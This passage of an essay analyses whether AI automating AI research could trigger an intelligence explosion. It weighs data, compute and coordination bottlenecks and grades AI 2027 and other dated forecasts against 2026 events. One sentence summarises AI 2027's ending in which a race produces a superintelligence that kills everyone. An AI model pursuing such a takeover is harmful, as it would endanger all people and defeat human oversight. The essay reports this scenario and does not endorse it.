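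Agents also have to avoid repeating one another's work and learn from one another's results. Better methods of organising them raise the limit, and whether an explosion happens depends on how quickly these methods improve. If the methods improve at least as fast as the effective workforce grows, the result of the basic model stands. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

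Nobody has measured which case applies. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof suggests that thousands of agents can work on one problem if people or software collect their best ideas, but mathematicians don't have to wait for training runs. Trammell expects a large one-off gain when machines replace people, since copies of a model can share code and results without years of education. Copies also tend to think alike, and he suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same task, such as speeding up the training of a small language model, and the same amount of time, to find the point at which extra agents stop helping.

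### Human text, synthetic data and slow feedback

Developers have been increasing training computation four- to fivefold a year, but pretraining depends on human writing, which does not grow nearly that fast. Developers can filter the text better, but Cunningham and colleagues think this is probably a one-time gain. They also cite an argument that most apparent progress in algorithms is really progress in data. If that is right, estimates of r may be too optimistic, because additional AI researchers could not always produce the data they needed.

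Models can make their own training data for tasks whose results can be checked. A model can write many mathematics problems and answers, and the developer keeps only those that pass a check. Developers also build training environments where a model earns points for good results, much like in a video game. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing itself. Since AI research includes a lot of coding and measurable experiments, such data could carry a feedback loop a long way before a shortage of human-written text became a problem.

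The people who build these environments find that experts are scarce. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several frontier companies, told Transformer for *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world" to hire for tasks on resisting malicious prompts. Red teamers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Companies now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, but they can't buy some knowledge, such as how to run an enormous computing cluster or choose between dozens of research projects, because nobody has written it down.

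Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, thinks collecting this knowledge would lengthen an explosion by several years. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, he would expect months of recording before anyone could start, and he would expect the first attempt to fail. Davidson, whom Transformer also interviewed, expects AI researchers to discover how to learn from far less data. Human learning shows that this is possible, since a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's cars needed vastly more practice.

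Reed and Davidson disagree mostly about whether one good learning method would work in every field. If it did, AI could develop it on tasks with quick feedback and then learn law or medicine from a few real examples. If not, each field would need its own data, and a model that does not understand a messy field can't generate realistic practice for it. Self-driving cars are the sceptics' best precedent. Companies developed them using simulation and practice, much as with AlphaZero, but took decades instead of hours because they had to test the cars safely on real roads. Even a very efficient learner would have to wait for some results. For example, a trial of whether a drug slows ageing could take 60 years.

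A shortage of data about research judgement could stop the feedback loop, because improving AI depends on that skill and it is the hardest one for models to practise. The loop could continue despite a shortage of data about law or medicine.

### Chips and electricity

According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the world's AI computing capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year. Training runs have been growing faster than that, so they use a rising share of the chips, which can't continue indefinitely. Electricity could limit growth sooner. If each year's chips did 1.4 times as much work per unit of electricity as the previous year's, sustaining the growth in computing would still require about 2.4 times as much power every year, or 13 times as much after three years.

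Local opposition is also slowing data centre construction. It led companies to cancel at least 20 US projects in the first three months of 2026. The projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion.

These shortages can't directly stop a software-driven explosion, which by definition needs no new chips. If σ is 1 or more, and r is high enough, a lack of electricity would only limit how far the explosion could go, since a fixed stock of chips can support only so much intelligence even with perfect software. If σ is below 1, the shortage matters much more, because once research reaches its ceiling, it can speed up only as fast as companies add chips. Any delay in connecting data centres to the grid then delays AI research.

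How much AI would improve in a software-driven explosion is even less certain than how quickly. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* falls between doubting that one will happen and expecting extremely rapid and sustained gains. It predicts a significant further acceleration at about the time AI surpasses top human experts across much of science and engineering, but acknowledges that its results depend heavily on guesswork.

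### Lambert's case for "lossy" self-improvement

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that many small frictions will absorb much of the gain from the feedback loop, though he does not expect any single limit to stop it. He expects AI to become central to building AI, but thinks progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential in hindsight. He draws on the "complexity brake", an idea from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen that further advances become more difficult as people understand intelligence better.

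Lambert's main example is the training that follows pretraining. An agent can improve one score by itself, but a frontier model has to be good at thousands of things, and a change that helps with one often harms another. He says over 90% of the work goes into the last 1% to 3% of performance. The best researchers are good at making many ideas work together, and no single score measures that skill. Software that would design neural networks automatically caused great excitement during his doctorate, but it never changed his job.

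He also doubts that people can direct huge numbers of agents. A researcher gains a lot from three or four, and some can manage 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks every day. He expects AI managers to have the same trouble. Finally, companies are unlikely to let AI control billions of dollars of computing power, so people will keep deciding which large experiments to run.

The best reply to Lambert is that estimates of r already include much of the friction he describes, because frontier models became far more complicated during the years from which researchers estimate it. His argument would lower r further only if complexity grew faster than before relative to the progress it brings, which may happen, though he does not show that it will. Some of the frictions also depend on people being in charge, and would weaken if companies trusted AI to coordinate the work.

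The transition could be rapid even if bottlenecks slow the feedback loop. Suppose people alone would need five years to get from AI that can do all the programming to AI that can do all the research. If programming agents made this work five times as fast, it would take one year, even if the speed-up never grew.

Lambert wrote in early 2026 that nothing had convinced him that progress would begin to take off. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which is evidence that friction had not absorbed the gains by October. But METR measured tasks with clear answers, where Lambert expected AI to do well. He mainly doubts progress in finding new approaches and combining many goals in one model, and the evidence from 2026 still mostly supports him on both.

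## AI 2027 and other dated forecasts, checked against events

Lambert didn't say by what year progress should have taken off if he is wrong, but many people who expect an explosion have named a year. In 1965 Good thought people would probably build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who popularised the word "singularity", wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Good was wrong, and Vinge's thirty years ran out in 2023, although 2030 is still four years away. Neither man could extrapolate from a measured trend in AI ability. Today's forecasters can, and they also make short-range predictions that anyone can check.

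### The milestones of AI 2027

The best-known of these forecasts is AI 2027. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. The forecast tells the story of a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own research. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Finds "AI 2027" Forecast Broadly on Track for Capabilities* (2026) describes its two endings, one in which a negotiated slowdown leads to a carefully managed future and one in which a race produces a superintelligence that kills everyone.

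The table shows the forecast behind the AI 2027 story, from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025). The speed-up is how much faster AI software improves than it would if people worked without AI.

| Milestone | Date in the story | Speed-up | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder, which does the programming in AI research as well as the best person, but faster and cheaply | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years |
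| Superhuman AI researcher, which does the whole job that well | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, vastly better than any person | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Superintelligence, vastly better than people at every mental task | December 2027 | 2,000 | |

The superhuman coder would finish programming tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best programmer. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected research to go only five times as fast, because people would still have to choose experiments and wait for the results.

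The dates depend almost entirely on these speed-ups. People alone would need about 118 years to get from the first milestone to the last. If the speed-up in each stage is the geometric mean of its starting and final values, the three stages take about four months, three months and seven weeks, which adds up to the nine months in the story. If the speed-up stopped growing at 25, the last 114 years of work would take more than four and a half years instead of four months.

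Kokotajlo and Lifland were less certain than the AI 2027 scenario suggests. Assuming a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, they put their median date for superintelligence at April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to after 2100. Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder was 2030.

### Criticism of the model

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI industry, called AI 2027 "a work of fiction, not a work of science". Other critics focused on its speed-ups. *When Decades Become Days* works out what a 2,500-fold speed-up might require: choosing experiments ten times better, learning five times as much from each, avoiding bugs that would have wasted half of them, and using 25 times less computing power per experiment. Any one of these would be remarkable, and the scenario requires something like all of them within months. In December 2025, Kokotajlo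 and Lifland added a disclaimer that their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from.

Other critics objected to the model that produced the date of the first milestone. It extrapolated METR's time horizons, partly on the assumption that each doubling would take less time than the last. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take only ten times as long as the first. With a first doubling of four and a half months, the time horizon becomes infinite in under four years, whether models start at one minute or one hour. The assumed 10% therefore matters far more than the data on current ability. Lifland changed the model in May 2025 after receiving feedback, and AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* records that this moved his forecast later, noticeably but not greatly.

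### How the forecast moved

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the original model had, in large part because the team now expected less help from AI before that point.

The dates soon moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Coding models had improved faster than either man expected.

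By August the AI Futures Project considered time horizons a weak basis for forecasts, and preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo assumed that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. Growing the gain from 1 to 19 takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. If programmers were only 1.04 times as fast, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the date would be two years later. With the fourfold speed-up from Anthropic's staff survey and a doubling time of three and a half months, it would be a year earlier.

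On 10 November, after METR reported on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher "will likely arrive at some point in 2027" unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group calculated from METR's figures that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the acceleration five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

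Within a year, the team moved its dates back by several years and then most of the way forward again. Swings this large show how little the evidence constrains the date, even though it is sensible to change a forecast when the evidence changes. The December revision also lowered the estimate of how much AI would help before full automation, but METR's central estimate suggests that the original, higher estimate was more accurate.

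### AI 2027 against events

The table compares some of the predictions with what had happened by December 2026. The results for 2025 come from the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026).

| Prediction | Date in the story | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software | Mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| An AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | OpenAI, by October 2025 |
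| Leading company earning $18 billion a year | Late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | Late 2025 | 0 to 2 months among the top US companies |
| China merges its AI projects and gives priority to getting chips | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
| AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast | End of 2026 | About 2.1 at Anthropic, but possibly 1.4 to 2.8 |
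| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | Not yet due |

The table's figures for software research are calculated from METR's estimates of the overall speed-up and were not published by METR. They assume that AI caused 80% of the speed-up and that growth in computing power always supplied half of the pace before it. At METR's central estimate, Anthropic is ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, but at the low end it is well behind.

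In February the AI Futures Project estimated that progress on its numerical predictions was running at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027. At that rate, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place during 2027. The figure depends on the averaging method, and counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In August the team raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. The team is grading its own predictions, but Johannes Haus, a consultant who split the story into 66 testable claims, had independently arrived at about 70%. Newsroom America reports that Haus's figure dates from before METR's findings.

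MIT Technology Review found AI 2027 largely correct about company revenue, data centre spending, power use, and coding and hacking ability, but much less accurate about social and economic effects and regulation. The AI Futures Project's largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would become in public opinion, where the survey it had chosen showed no change.

Most of the successful predictions so far are weak evidence for an explosion in 2027. Someone who expected AI companies to keep growing quickly, without any feedback loop, could also have predicted rising revenue, more data centres and better coding. AI 2027 differs in predicting that AI will make research go faster and faster. METR's estimate is the first good sign of this, but a doubling is far short of a 25-fold increase, let alone a 2,000-fold one.

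### Forecasters who expected too little

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events) about several AI milestones. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave it 8.6%. Across this and three other benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

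The same ranking appears in more recent forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, followed by AI experts. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

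People who follow AI closely made the same mistake. Cotra published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. About a month later, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that the software engineering forecasts already felt "much too conservative". Greenblatt had expected AI's time horizon on easily checked programming tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tests, but now thinks it is about twenty times as long, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). This was one reason he raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%. He also found that AI's judgement was improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to act as an agent.

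Greenblatt seems to have underestimated the feedback as well. In *My picture of the present in AI* (April 2026), he estimated that engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic had sped up by a factor of 1.6, but AI progress by only 1.15 or 1.2. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. METR's central estimate implies 1.7, but the low end of its range implies about 1.2, so Greenblatt could still turn out to be right.

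Not every prediction was too low. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) finds AI revenue meaningfully below the roughly $100 billion a year sketched in a well-known 2024 forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, but found that it was only somewhat faster than before and included no very large jumps.

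### METR's pilot study of acceleration

Few forecasters have answered a precise question about acceleration. In August 2025 METR published *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the probability that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

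The two groups mostly agreed once they imagined AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month. The superforecasters' median then rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, to 20.5%. But they disagreed about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, the experts' median was over 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The two groups still disagreed when they assumed that the acceleration had happened.

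Eighteen people are too few to make these medians very reliable, and nobody can score them yet. The last two-year period that could count is 2027–2028, so progress would have to average three times its old pace across those two years. METR's central estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was twice the old pace, though on a different measure. The outcome that most participants thought unlikely would therefore require progress to accelerate further soon, but the increase would no longer have to be enormous.

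### Current forecasts

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa | February 2026 | 99% automation of AI research in about 2032 |
| Greenblatt | Spring 2026 | Just under a 30% chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 |
| Clark | Spring 2026 | A "likely chance (60%+)" of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher "will likely arrive at some point in 2027" |
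| Patel | 13 November 2026 | AI equal to the best human AI researchers is "only a couple of years away", possibly months |

Clark forecasts an AI system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", so his forecast could come true while people still run the research. He gives it only a 30% chance of coming true in 2027 because he has doubts about AI's creativity. If no such system exists by the end of 2028, he will conclude that the current approach has "some fundamental deficiency" that people must fix.

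Patel changed his mind the most. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was "at least the better part of a decade" away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and "plausibly as early as next year". Mathematics was a major reason for the change, as explained in his argument about well-defined problems.

The agreement among the November forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks. Patel, Cotra and Lifland's team all relied on METR's heavily redacted report, so if METR's estimate is too high, all their forecasts are probably too early. The forecasters also talk to one another. Patel worked on parts of his essay with Thomas Larsen, who writes for the AI Futures Project, and Cotra thanked Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for their help with hers.

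Sceptics rarely give dates, and nobody can test Naam's doubts about a runaway until fully autonomous AI exists. Marcus, however, made a dated bet at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI. He bet that AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, making Nobel-calibre discoveries and translating written proofs into a form that a computer can check. Claude's work on Fermat's Last Theorem suggests that AI can already do much of the proof translation. Marcus could win even if AI had automated most AI research, because several of the tasks have little to do with that research.

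### Commercial interest

Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares, and investors will pay more if they believe that AI is about to transform research. That is a good reason to give a bare announcement little weight. If you think there is a 20% chance that automated research is near, and that company leaders would announce it 90% of the time if it were near and 60% of the time if it were not, an announcement should raise your estimate only to 27%. The lack of an announcement would be stronger evidence. As the AI Futures Project points out, if nobody at these companies expected to automate coding by 2029, that would be a pretty good reason to think it won't happen.

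But a commercial interest does not make an argument wrong. Clark's essay uses mostly public benchmarks, which anyone can check. Company leaders also see unreleased models, which may be why Todd found their forecasts only slightly off. Todd's sample covers 18 months of fast progress, when optimists were likely to do well, so it is weak evidence of how they would do in a slowdown.

Companies also have reasons to avoid giving early dates, since admitting to a dramatic acceleration can bring closer scrutiny from regulators and extra duties under their own safety policies. Some of the earliest dates come from people outside the companies. Kokotajlo, who broke with OpenAI in 2024, expects automated research sooner than Clark does. He also has a good record. *Introducing AI 2027* describes his 2021 forecast of the years up to 2026 as reading like a garbled but basically reasonable history. But he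 became well known partly because that forecast did well, and among many people making predictions, someone was likely to do well by luck.
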